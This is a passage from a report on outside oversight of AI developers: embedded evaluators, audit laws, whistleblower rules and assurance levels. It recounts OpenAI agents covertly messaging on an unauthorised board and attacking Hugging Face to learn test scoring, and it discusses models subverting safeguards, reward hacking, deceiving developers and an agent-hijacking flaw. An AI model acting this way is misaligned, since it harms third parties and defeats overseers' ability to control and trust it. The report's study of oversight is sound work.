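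This is good evidence that a skilled in-house team can miss things an outsider finds quickly. It is much weaker evidence about how many flaws remained, because one person examined only a subset of the systems. The overlap between insiders' and outsiders' findings would give a rough estimate. Suppose that Anthropic already knew of 20 flaws, and that the outsider found 10, including four of those 20. The outsider would have found a fifth of the flaws Anthropic knew about. If the outsider also found a fifth of all the flaws, there would be 50 in total, including 24 that nobody had found. The true number would probably be higher, since both sides tend to find the easy flaws first. Developers could publish these counts without describing the vulnerabilities.

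### Six days at OpenAI

The second embedded assessment followed the attack on Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI's staff worked out on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that the company's own agents had probably carried it out, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident and Fortune's coverage.

OpenAI let two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research into its offices to investigate. METR's report of 26 August found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored, and METR thought stealing the answers was less important to them. OpenAI published its own technical report the same day, so it is hard to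 tell how much the company would have disclosed without outside investigators.

The investigators had serious handicaps. They couldn't send questions to the model involved and had no direct access to the relevant infrastructure data, as Charnock and colleagues explain. They also had very little time. OpenAI first gave them two days on site and later invited them back twice, for a total of six days, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). If all three investigators had spent six eight-hour days only on the messages and files, they would have had about seven seconds for each message or file.

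They therefore left much of the reading to AI agents. They acknowledged in their report that these agents had much worse judgement and were much less reliable than human researchers. Greenblatt wrote afterwards that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing important details. He also wrote that the field lacks good ways to understand what many agents are doing when they work together, so a longer visit would have solved only part of the problem.

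Mother Jones is not a neutral source on OpenAI because its parent organisation is suing the company, but its account of the investigation's limits largely matches what the investigators said.

### The September pledges

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators without waiting for its rivals. He argued that they were key to verifying that developers follow their stated safety practices. Sam Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would do the same, with "employee-like access". Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

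The phrase "employee-like" needs a definition, since an ordinary employee of an AI company can't see everything either. Charnock and colleagues propose giving evaluators the same access as staff who do similar risk assessments, or as senior alignment researchers. If the company refuses a request for more, it should explain why to the evaluator. Their other main recommendations are:

- Evaluators should examine at least the monitoring of internal agents, the restrictions on those agents, and whether models remain aligned throughout training and use.
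- Their work should be continuous, with targeted investigations after serious incidents or major changes.
- They should publish detailed reports at least every quarter. The developer may redact sensitive information but not unfavourable findings, and evaluators should disclose whether redactions affect their conclusions.
- A senior employee should be accountable for the company's response, and the company should publish which recommendations it will adopt.
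- Serious or unresolved concerns should go to the board or a similar body. As the practice matures, they should also go to a government body if the company's own oversight has failed.

Companies have reasonable objections to some of this. Evaluators in the building may come across trade secrets unrelated to their task, and a report of wrongdoing could help someone sue the company. Staff also have to spend time explaining things to the evaluators. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervision, limits on what evaluators can take off site, cooling-off periods before they work elsewhere, and standard contracts. They also point out that working on site can improve security, because evaluators can use sensitive systems there instead of receiving copies. Government inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production.

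Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations*, published on 30 September 2026, warned that the pledges might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on development decisions. The open letter from the researchers OpenAI dismissed in October also asked for embedded assessors.

### What Anthropic let METR publish

METR's longest review at Anthropic ran from 12 August to 29 October. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in a statement carried by ETV Bharat that the review had begun well before the September pledge and was separate from the promised evaluators.

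METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team had 11 weeks to examine internal results for released and unreleased models, data on computing power and staffing, and employee surveys. The team also interviewed about 15 employees. METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models.

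It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace, with a wide margin of uncertainty. It also tentatively estimated that AI use accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. The estimate of a doubled pace depends heavily on the method, and Lorica notes that it falls to 1.4 times when the calculation includes other companies' models.

The access affected METR's findings. Anthropic's system card for a smaller model, Haiku 5.5, had put the speed-up at 1.7 times. METR said its own figure was higher because it included data from models that Anthropic had not released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR could also assess the company's internal surveys. In informal Slack polls, employees estimated that the latest model made them up to 12 times faster. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because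 people had answered with little effort and one person working faster doesn't speed up the whole company equally.

Readers can't check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR disclosed this at the top of the report and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

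McCandlish replied that METR had been completely free to reach its own conclusions. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and would give others a roadmap for going faster, making the risks worse. This is a fairly strong argument for this subject, because evidence of the danger could also help others create it. The argument is also convenient for Anthropic, since the redactions protect its lead over competitors, and outsiders can't tell whether a given passage was redacted for safety or commercial reasons.

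The review gives outsiders METR's judgment in addition to Anthropic's. METR's is more credible because METR doesn't sell Claude and its conclusion made Anthropic look closer to a danger threshold. But outsiders still have to trust METR, and another evaluator could not repeat the analysis from the published report.

### Accenture at Anthropic

Accenture, which Anthropic brought in as a paid outside evaluator in September, has other business with the company. In December 2025 Anthropic announced that the two firms were forming a joint business group with a practice built around Claude, and that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on the model. Accenture also sells Cyber.AI, a cybersecurity platform that it launched with Anthropic.

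A serious finding against Claude could therefore hurt a business that Accenture is building on Claude. Accountants call this a self-interest threat, and because of it Accenture would probably lack independence in appearance even if every evaluator were honest. Anthropic also controls the fee, as the plants did in Gujarat.

Unlike small evaluators, Accenture has plenty of staff and consultants who are used to checking how large companies follow their own procedures. Its commercial ties would matter more for judgements, such as whether a model's odd behaviour in a test is a warning sign or a glitch, than for questions that records can settle, such as whether the right people approved a release.

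### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four evaluators. Apollo Research specialises in models that secretly work against their developers. Transluce is a non-profit research lab that studies how models behave. Goodfire works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. The fourth, METR, had recently helped OpenAI stress-test its monitoring.

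The table compares their terms with those of METR's review at Anthropic. A dash means that the point is unclear.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | Goodfire at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Measure how far AI speeds up research | Check whether models subvert safeguards | Look for misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run | Judge OpenAI's own alignment tests | Monitor and debug training runs |
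| Payment and other ties | Repeat reviewer for Anthropic | Earlier joint research with OpenAI | Repeat evaluator for OpenAI | No fee; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace | OpenAI reportedly considered buying it |
| Staff | Small team | Six | – | OpenAI approves each person | Interpretability researchers |
| Duration | 11 weeks | Four months | – | Six weeks; about eight more planned for 2027 | – |
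| Access | Internal data, with limits | Agreed models, code and data | Versions of the model, records and monitoring from one run | A few models and selected tests | "Deep access", undefined |
| Employees they may talk to | About 15 interviewed | Those OpenAI authorises | – | Researchers OpenAI has approved | – |
| Redaction | Any non-public information | Confidential information, but not merely unfavourable findings | – | Non-public information; no results on internal-only models | – |
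| Where disputes go | – | – | – | OpenAI executives, then the Safety and Security Committee | – |

Transluce's terms are the clearest. Its staff start in early December and will examine tests for problems such as deception and reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what the test intended. They can ask for more access as they work, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will report what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions, so OpenAI has to consider how refusing a reasonable request will look to readers.

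Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* also describes a bigger restriction, which bars Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Outsiders know least about these models, and internal models carried out the Hugging Face attack. The Safety and Security Committee will receive the complete, unredacted findings, and Transluce can raise concerns with it directly.

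This may be the most valuable term in any of the agreements, because it gives the committee information that OpenAI's managers can't edit. It is unclear whether the other assessors have the same right.

Apollo Research will examine four claims: that training didn't give models a reason to subvert their developers' controls, that strong tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models haven't tried it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it if they did. Apollo will publish two reports, which will include the questions it couldn't assess. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes its right to explain these limits publicly as an essential part of the agreement.

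Because the developer puts its claims in writing, outsiders can recognise when those claims are wrong. However, Apollo's access covers only the agreed claims, models and periods, so a problem that none of the four claims mentions is outside the scope of its work.

METR can set its own priorities in its first task, but only within OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed a broader survey of misaligned behaviour. A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, still needs an agreed scope. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents, giving Hugging Face as an example.

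Goodfire is the least like an independent evaluator. OpenAI describes its own researchers as the main audience for Goodfire's work, although Goodfire will publish some findings. thezvi thinks the arrangement looks like contract work, and cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is slight evidence of Goodfire's independence, but interpretability research may make OpenAI's models safer without giving outsiders much assurance.

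### Who the assessors may talk to

Employees often know which test was rushed or which warning led to no action, and logs may not record this. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, made this point in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees at all, and that none could read the company's internal Slack.

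Apollo may talk to employees whom OpenAI has authorised, and it can suggest others. If anyone else approaches its evaluators, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so a worried employee can't raise concerns with them without OpenAI knowing. By contrast, Congress gave Boeing's delegates a legal right to contact the FAA directly.

Suppose 500 employees work on a model and four of them know about a serious problem, just as four Boeing delegates knew about the simulator test. If OpenAI authorised 20 of the 500 at random, the evaluators would have about a 15% chance of being able to talk freely to at least one of the four. A company could make that chance much higher or lower by choosing the 20 deliberately. Apollo has the right to suggest names, but this helps only if it already has some idea who knows what.

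Apollo also can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This is reasonable because an employee may be mistaken or repeating gossip. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Readers would then know there was a disagreement, but not what it was about.

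The October dismissals make these rules more restrictive in practice, because employees may now hesitate to talk even to an evaluator OpenAI has approved.

### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

Transluce wrote that its access was "not comparable" to an employee's, so the facts are largely undisputed. Mikita Balesni, one of the dismissed researchers, recalled watching outside auditors negotiate over small improvements in access during his last week at OpenAI. He had asked colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?" Tomek Korbak, another of the three, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to withdraw quietly. Both men have a grievance against OpenAI, but the published terms support them on this point.

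OpenAI's replies mostly address different points. Lama Ahmad, who leads its assurance work, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use, chosen because they mattered most for testing key safety claims. Gaby Raila, a spokesperson, said no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that the company expects to deepen the relationships over time. She added that assessors can ask to speak to employees not yet on the approved list and have a way to get statements from OpenAI about things they learned informally.

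OpenAI also linked the programme to its commitments under the White House accord, a voluntary agreement that the leading companies signed in September. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* treats this as an admission that political pressure forced OpenAI to act, though OpenAI's own statement did not go that far. thezvi thinks the programme plausibly meets the accord but falls short of Altman's pledge, which OpenAI's announcement did not mention. He still welcomes it, because the evaluators are credible and no one compelled OpenAI to invite them.

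The pilots could be a sensible first stage. Given full access, an evaluator that has never worked inside OpenAI would waste some of its time, and OpenAI would learn what goes wrong from six weeks with Transluce. Transluce's plans for broader access in 2027 give this view some support, although the two sides have not finalised the details. If OpenAI was only starting small, the terms should loosen noticeably over the next year.

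None of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, as thezvi points out, and extra time alone will not close that gap. Amodei had given such checks as the main reason for having embedded evaluators, and they are also where outsiders are at the smallest disadvantage. OpenAI has instead had the evaluators assess misaligned models, where in-house staff know most. Those assessments probably do need someone in the building. But an evaluator could also have compared a year of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations with what the leadership did, which would have answered a question that no model test can.

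UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable. This is the right rule, and Charnock and colleagues recommend a similar one for redactions. But it is hard to enforce, because almost any embarrassing document in an AI company also contains something confidential. An independent person with clearance, perhaps appointed by the Safety and Security Committee, could look at what OpenAI withheld and judge whether the stated reason was true.

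### The cost, and the evaluators' own ties

The early assessments were small. METR's first review at Anthropic took one person three weeks, and the Hugging Face investigation took at most 18 person-days on site. Apollo's pilot is far larger, at 24 person-months if all six evaluators work full time.

Continuous assessment would need even more people. If each of the three areas that Charnock and colleagues recommend needed a team the size of Apollo's all year, a developer would host 18 evaluators, and five developers would host 90. If each evaluator cost $500,000 a year including overheads, which is an invented figure, each developer's programme would cost $9 million a year. The price OpenAI reportedly considered paying for Goodfire would fund one such programme for more than 500 years. Developers could therefore easily afford to fund a common pool, but finding 90 people with the right skills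 who did not already work for a developer would be harder.

METR accepts donations. Transluce refused a fee, which removes one of the pressures that mattered in Gujarat, but OpenAI still chose Transluce and will help decide whether the follow-up happens. Free computing and office space are a much smaller inducement than a fee, and an evaluator could hardly work inside the company without them.

METR deserves particular scrutiny because outsiders rely on it so much. It has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, measured the pace of Anthropic's research, investigated OpenAI's worst known incident and agreed to assess OpenAI's largest training run. An organisation whose influence depends on access has a reason to stay on good terms with the companies that grant it, even if it takes no money from them. METR's researchers also belong to a small professional community that includes the developers'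 safety staff, as Greenblatt's Signal messages with some of the dismissed employees show. Accountants would call this a familiarity threat. Evaluators may go easy on a company because they like the people there, or take the safety staff's side in a dispute with management.

METR's record is the best evidence against the first worry. It rejected Anthropic's argument about automated research, said publicly that Anthropic had redacted most of its best evidence, and in October described the access an outside evaluator should have, which was more than OpenAI then gave it. An evaluator mainly trying to please its hosts would have avoided at least some of this. But METR's record can't show how it would behave if a company threatened to stop inviting it, since Anthropic and OpenAI have both kept asking it back.

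## Laws and public bodies that check developers' own testing

No law requires the embedded assessments at Anthropic and OpenAI, so either company can decline to renew them. Most of the laws passed by late 2026 leave the checking to developers, who must write and publish their own safety rules and report on their own tests. Illinois is the first American state to require an outside audit, and the first audits are not due until 2028.

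### Where the developer's own word is enough

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 puts its heaviest product rules on "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. For most of these, the company checks its own system against the rules, signs a declaration that it complies and puts the product on sale. An outside body must inspect certain biometric systems if the company has not followed official standards. Outside inspection is also required for products, such as some medical devices, that already needed it under other laws. The company usually chooses the outside body, which must be independent of the company and its competitors. When a company checks its own system, authorities can later demand the paperwork and make the company fix or withdraw the product.

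Self-assessment is defensible for a large market of products that mostly pose modest risks, and Europe has long accepted it for many consumer goods. It is harder to defend for the few developers whose models could cause a catastrophe. The Act gives those developers separate duties, including adversarial testing, but lets them do the testing themselves.

Companies can sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories agree to bring in independent outside evaluators as well as running their own tests, unless they have searched properly and found nobody qualified, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, or the new model is at least as safe as an earlier one that met the code's conditions. The first exception is reasonable while evaluators are scarce. The second is a bigger gap because the developer makes the comparison,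 and may rely on the same in-house tests that the evaluators would have checked.

If a problem arises with a model, the European Commission can run its own evaluation, restrict or withdraw the model, and fine the developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore be fined up to €300 million.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state. California allows 15 days for most reports and New York 72 hours. Fines reach $1 million per violation in California and $3 million for repeat violations in New York. Neither law requires an outside audit (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). The risk of a fine for lying in published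 documents gives a developer's statements some weight, but the state can impose one only if somebody discovers the lie.

### The Illinois audit

In July 2026 Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, which closely follows the California and New York laws in its definitions and structure, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Its main addition is an audit requirement. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with more than 10²⁶ operations of computing power must hire an independent third party to conduct an audit every year.

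The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the act's section on safety frameworks. The section requires the developer to publish a framework, follow it, and summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have real power.

The developer still writes the framework and chooses the danger thresholds in it, so a company with lax rules can pass. Since the Illinois act punishes a company for breaking its own framework, a vague framework is safer than a precise one. Anthropic had moved some of its plans into non-binding goals months before Illinois passed the act.

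Another, more demanding part of the same section bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so an auditor has grounds to examine what a company claimed as well as which procedures it followed. For example, an auditor would have had to consider Anthropic's August statement about how much its research had sped up, which METR thought understated the acceleration. The statement probably complied, because it was true and the act excuses reasonable statements made in good faith.

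To keep audits independent, the act bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other and bars fees that depend on the result. It is unclear whether "financial interest" would cover a partnership like Accenture's with Anthropic, since a business partner need not own any part of the other firm. The developer also chooses the auditor and decides whether to rehire it, the same arrangement that led to so many false passes for Gujarat's factories.

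The auditor gets all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the company published. The company may require the auditor to read them on site and may forbid notes or copies. The act doesn't mention interviews with staff.

The company must publish the audit report within 30 days of receiving it, but may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security or public safety. It must explain the redactions as far as it safely can, and send the same redacted version to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The act also allows these redactions when officials ask for access to the report, so the state has no clear right to see more of the report than the public does. An attorney general who was already investigating the company might well obtain the full version, but the reason to investigate might be in the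 redacted parts.

After a bad audit, the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The larger fine is about two days' revenue for the smallest company the audit rule covers. The act doesn't let the attorney general stop a release. The first fine is roughly the price of a fairly thorough audit, so a company that cared only about money might skip its first audit, though most companies would care more about bad publicity.

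The incident reports have a similar limit. A developer must tell the state about a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 if someone is in imminent danger. Most of the definition covers only incidents that cause death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The exception is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face attack might have qualified under that clause, but lawyers could have disputed this well past the 72-hour deadline.

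### Designated auditors whom nobody has to hire

SB 813, one of two laws California Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026, gives a state agency until January 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI systems. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), these organizations can charge the companies they assess market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. They must also be free of the company's control. The agency can withdraw a designation over a conflict of interest or poor work.

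*Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, says SB 813 creates a first-in-the-nation framework for outside assessment. However, the law expressly does not require any developer to use it. The main incentive to use it is that a court may treat an audit as relevant, though not conclusive, when somebody sues over harm from a model. The working groups that advise on standards must include engineers from competing AI companies, who have the expertise but also an interest in standards their employers can meet.

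The second law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors by January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may sell or carry out the audits it covers. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors may not seek a job with a company while auditing it, or accept an audit if a relationship with the company would reasonably be expected to impair their judgement. An earlier version also banned them from joining the company for 12 months afterwards, but the official summary of the signed law does not include that ban. An auditor can therefore still hope to be hired by the company, provided neither side discusses a job until the audit is over.

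Illinois will need auditors in 2028, a year before California has to open its register of auditors. The Illinois act requires them to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", and it is doubtful that any exist for AI. Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce raised this objection to AB 1405 at a hearing, according to Citizen Portal, calling the bill premature and warning that a register without clear standards would encourage audits of questionable quality. She spoke for businesses that would have to pay for such audits, but the problem is real, because a register can help people find out who did a bad audit only once there is agreement on what a good one looks like.

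### The White House accord and the FRONTIER Act

On 29 September 2026 the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Donald Trump. It runs to one page and has four layers, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*:

1. Controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment, and stop it from breaking into other systems.
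2. An in-house team with the power to check that those controls work and get problems fixed.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from both.

On paper this arrangement is good and similar to the one banks use. The second and fourth layers address the reporting line, which the state laws mostly leave to the company. But nobody can enforce the accord. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method, and the signatories will work out standards among themselves. Published descriptions don't mention any report to the public. Trump called the accord "morally binding", while Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves".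 Satya Nadella of Microsoft attended the meeting but did not sign.

A federal law would replace much of this if Congress passed one. In June, Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) described a draft that would require two audits a year by federally certified private verifiers and, for three years, block state laws on how companies build AI models. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, who wrote the draft, then split it into separate bills. They introduced the safety rules on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act, which would vary developers' duties with their size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

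Fathom (2026), a non-profit that has long campaigned for this kind of verification, says the bill would hold developers and verifiers to one public standard, adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk. If so, it would improve on Illinois, where the standard is largely the company's own framework. The government could also revoke the licence of a verifier whose work proved unreliable. But Fathom complains that officials could not make a company close a gap in its safeguards until a catastrophe was imminent.

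On 17 September the bill was in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. According to Saxena (2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*), Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a floor vote in December was possible. Trahan's office said the legislation would "federalize" the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Congress could displace the Illinois audit before anyone has carried one out.

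| Rule | Who checks | Who pays | What independence means | Who sees the result | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most high-risk systems | The company | The company | Nothing required | Authorities, on request | Correction, withdrawal or a fine |
| EU code of practice | Outside evaluators, with two exceptions | Normally the company | Evaluators from outside the company | The EU's AI Office | Fines or limits on the model, under the Act |
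| California SB 53 | The company | The company | Nothing required | The public, in the company's words | Fine of up to $1 million |
| New York RAISE Act | The company | The company | Nothing required | The public, in the company's words | Fine of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | Outside auditor, yearly | The company | No financial interest; fee not tied to result | The public and the state, with redactions | Fine of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
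| California SB 813 | Designated verifier, if the company hires one | The company | No control by the company; fee not tied to result | Not specified | Possible use in a lawsuit |
| California AB 1405 | Registered auditor | Not specified | No relationship likely to impair judgement | The company | Not specified; a bad auditor can lose registration |
| White House accord | In-house team and outside auditor | Not specified | Not defined | A board committee | The committee sees that it gets fixed |

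### Staff who report problems

An auditor who reads only documents depends on employees to explain what the documents leave out. Illinois and California forbid developers to punish "covered" employees for reporting a serious danger or a breach of the law. These are employees whose job is to deal with the risk of critical safety incidents. In Illinois, other employees must rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

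The Illinois act protects reports to state officials, federal authorities, the employee's superiors, and colleagues with authority to investigate. A large developer must also offer an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and pass the reports to its officers and directors every quarter. Officers and directors do not receive reports that accuse them.

The list doesn't include outside evaluators or the auditor that the same act requires. OpenAI's dispute with Tomek Korbak concerned his contacts with METR, so this kind of protection would probably not have covered him. There is a reason to keep the list short, since an employee who could legally tell any outside researcher about a danger might also reveal a lot of other confidential information. But adding the statutory auditor would risk little, because it already has access to confidential material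 and a duty to protect it.

European protection is broader. The EU's whistleblower directive applies to breaches of the AI Act and covers contractors and former staff as well as employees. It also protects people who go public if the authorities failed to act or the danger is imminent. California's AB 1405 is unusual in protecting the auditors' own employees. An audit firm may not retaliate against a junior auditor who complains that a superior softened a report, or that nobody took the samples, as happened in Gujarat's pollution audits.

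### Public evaluators

Britain and the United States also have government bodies that test models themselves. These bodies don't sell anything to developers, so a developer can't threaten to withhold a fee.

The UK AI Security Institute began in 2023. By 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year, far more than most outside evaluators can spend. Congress allowed its US counterpart, part of the Commerce Department, up to $10 million in 2024. In 2025 the government renamed that body the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and gave it a remit that put more emphasis on supporting American industry. Public bodies are independent of the developers, but ministers and presidents can change what they look for.

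In 2025, OpenAI gave CAISI early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that can use a computer on a person's behalf, and CAISI's staff found two security flaws that OpenAI had missed. An attacker who combined the flaws with a way of hijacking the agent could have controlled the computer it was using and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws within one business day. The British institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in the company's protections against biological misuse.

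OpenAI published this account itself, and companies are most likely to publicise findings they fixed quickly. Even so, a small public team found something serious that in-house testers had missed.

Both institutes need the developers' consent. No statute gives the British institute a right of access, and the American institute's access rests on voluntary agreements. An executive order Trump signed in June 2026 keeps access voluntary. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) describes its framework as a continuation of the commitments that the Biden White House obtained in 2023. According to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026), the order asks for a month of access before a release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft.

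Requiring developers' consent creates a selection problem, because those with the most to hide have the most reason to refuse. If 20 of 100 models were dangerous, and developers refused to let the institutes test half of the dangerous ones but none of the safe ones, all ten untested models would be dangerous. If the institutes published a list of refusals, readers could work this out without any test. A public body could publish such a list without new legal powers, though it might lose some of its existing access.

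### What different audits can establish

A law can require an audit without specifying how deep it should go. Brundage and colleagues try to describe that depth with four AI Assurance Levels, so that a reader knows what a clean report rules out. They also estimate costs, but attach "very high uncertainty" to the estimates.

| Level | Time and access | What it can detect | What it can miss | Cost |
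|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; test access and some documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out | Differences between the documents and real practice | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months; logs, decision records and interviews | Careless work and cherry-picked results | Trouble in areas nobody sampled; clever fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years; full access to models and staff | Most concealment, including large secret training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million a year |
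| 4, very high | Continuous; several teams, surprise inspections and checks on hardware | Deliberate deception, even on a small scale | Methods of evasion that no expert has thought of | Several million a year |

At level 1, the auditor mostly takes the company's statements at face value. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some other professions would not call this an audit. Even for this lowest level, they require more than a company's own internal auditors, whom they consider too close to the company to provide credible assurance by themselves.

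At level 2, the auditor repeats a sample of the company's own tests and confirms that the model it examined is the one the public is using. Brundage and colleagues say such an auditor might conclude, for example, that the company followed its release rules for a particular model. This is close to what Illinois wants to know. A level 1 audit can't establish it, so if Illinois companies buy the cheapest audit that satisfies the act, they may get a clean report on that question from an audit too shallow to answer it.

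Sampling limits level 2 as well. Suppose a company made 40 decisions under its framework in a year and broke its own rules in two. An auditor who examined ten at random would have about a 56% chance of missing both violations (30/40 × 29/39). Examining 20 would reduce that to about 24%. Governance records are fairly quick to read, so auditors have little reason to examine only a few.

Level 3 requires that someone other than the audited company pay for the audit. None of the laws above provides for this, so a developer that obeyed all of them would still fall short of level 3, however much access it gave. Brundage and colleagues thought level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, if serious investment began soon. Level 4 is meant for uses such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China, where each side must assume that the other will cheat.

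The levels are a proposal, and nobody has yet measured whether a level 2 audit catches more than a level 1 audit. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic using internal data and staff interviews. This work had much in common with a level 2 audit, but it covered one question instead of the whole company. Even so, a label that shows what an audit could not have found is more useful to readers than the word "independent".

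### Whether a regulator would do better

People usually object to a regulator because of cost, delay and the shortage of skilled staff. Cost is the weakest objection for the largest developers. Two level 2 audits a year, at $1 million each, would cost 0.4% of the revenue of a company just above the Illinois threshold. The public costs are also modest. California's agency estimated that an earlier version of the auditor register would cost $5–10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025), which is a lot for a list of auditors but very little for an industry this size. Small developers could less easily afford such costs, but the revenue thresholds exempt them.

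Delay matters more when a check comes before a release. If major models appear roughly every 110 days, a month of government testing for each one takes up 27% of the gap between them, and the 90 days in the earlier draft of the executive order would have taken up 82%. An annual check on how a company makes decisions need not hold up any release, though three models might appear between checks. Brundage and colleagues would therefore time each check according to what it examines, much as Gomez and colleagues suggested for internal auditors.

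The shortage of skilled people is the hardest problem to solve. Embedding teams at five developers year-round could take about 90 people, nearly as many as the British institute's technical staff in 2025. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover four kinds of risk (misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI), and few people are expert in all of them.

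Strict independence rules make the shortage worse. In other fields, regulators worry when one client provides more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees. An auditor with equal-sized clients would need at least seven to stay under 15%, and there are hardly that many leading developers. Many experts also own shares in these companies. Brundage and colleagues suggest barring lead auditors from holding a direct stake, but letting specialists who hold one do narrow tasks if they disclose it. A government could adopt the same rule for its own staff, though it would still struggle to match the salaries that developers pay.

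A regulator can fail even when it has enough staff and legal power. The bank supervisors who received JPMorgan's warnings did nothing with them, and FAA managers overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour. A new AI agency is unlikely to understand a model better than the people who trained it.

The main argument for a regulator is that it can demand records from an unwilling company, hear from employees without the company's permission, and punish false statements. It can do this without running every test itself. It could also choose the auditors, which Illinois leaves to the developers. The state already plans to charge each large developer a share of the cost of administering its act. If that charge also covered the audits, and the state assigned an auditor to each company, Illinois would have most of the arrangement that worked in Gujarat.

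## Whether safety work pays commercially

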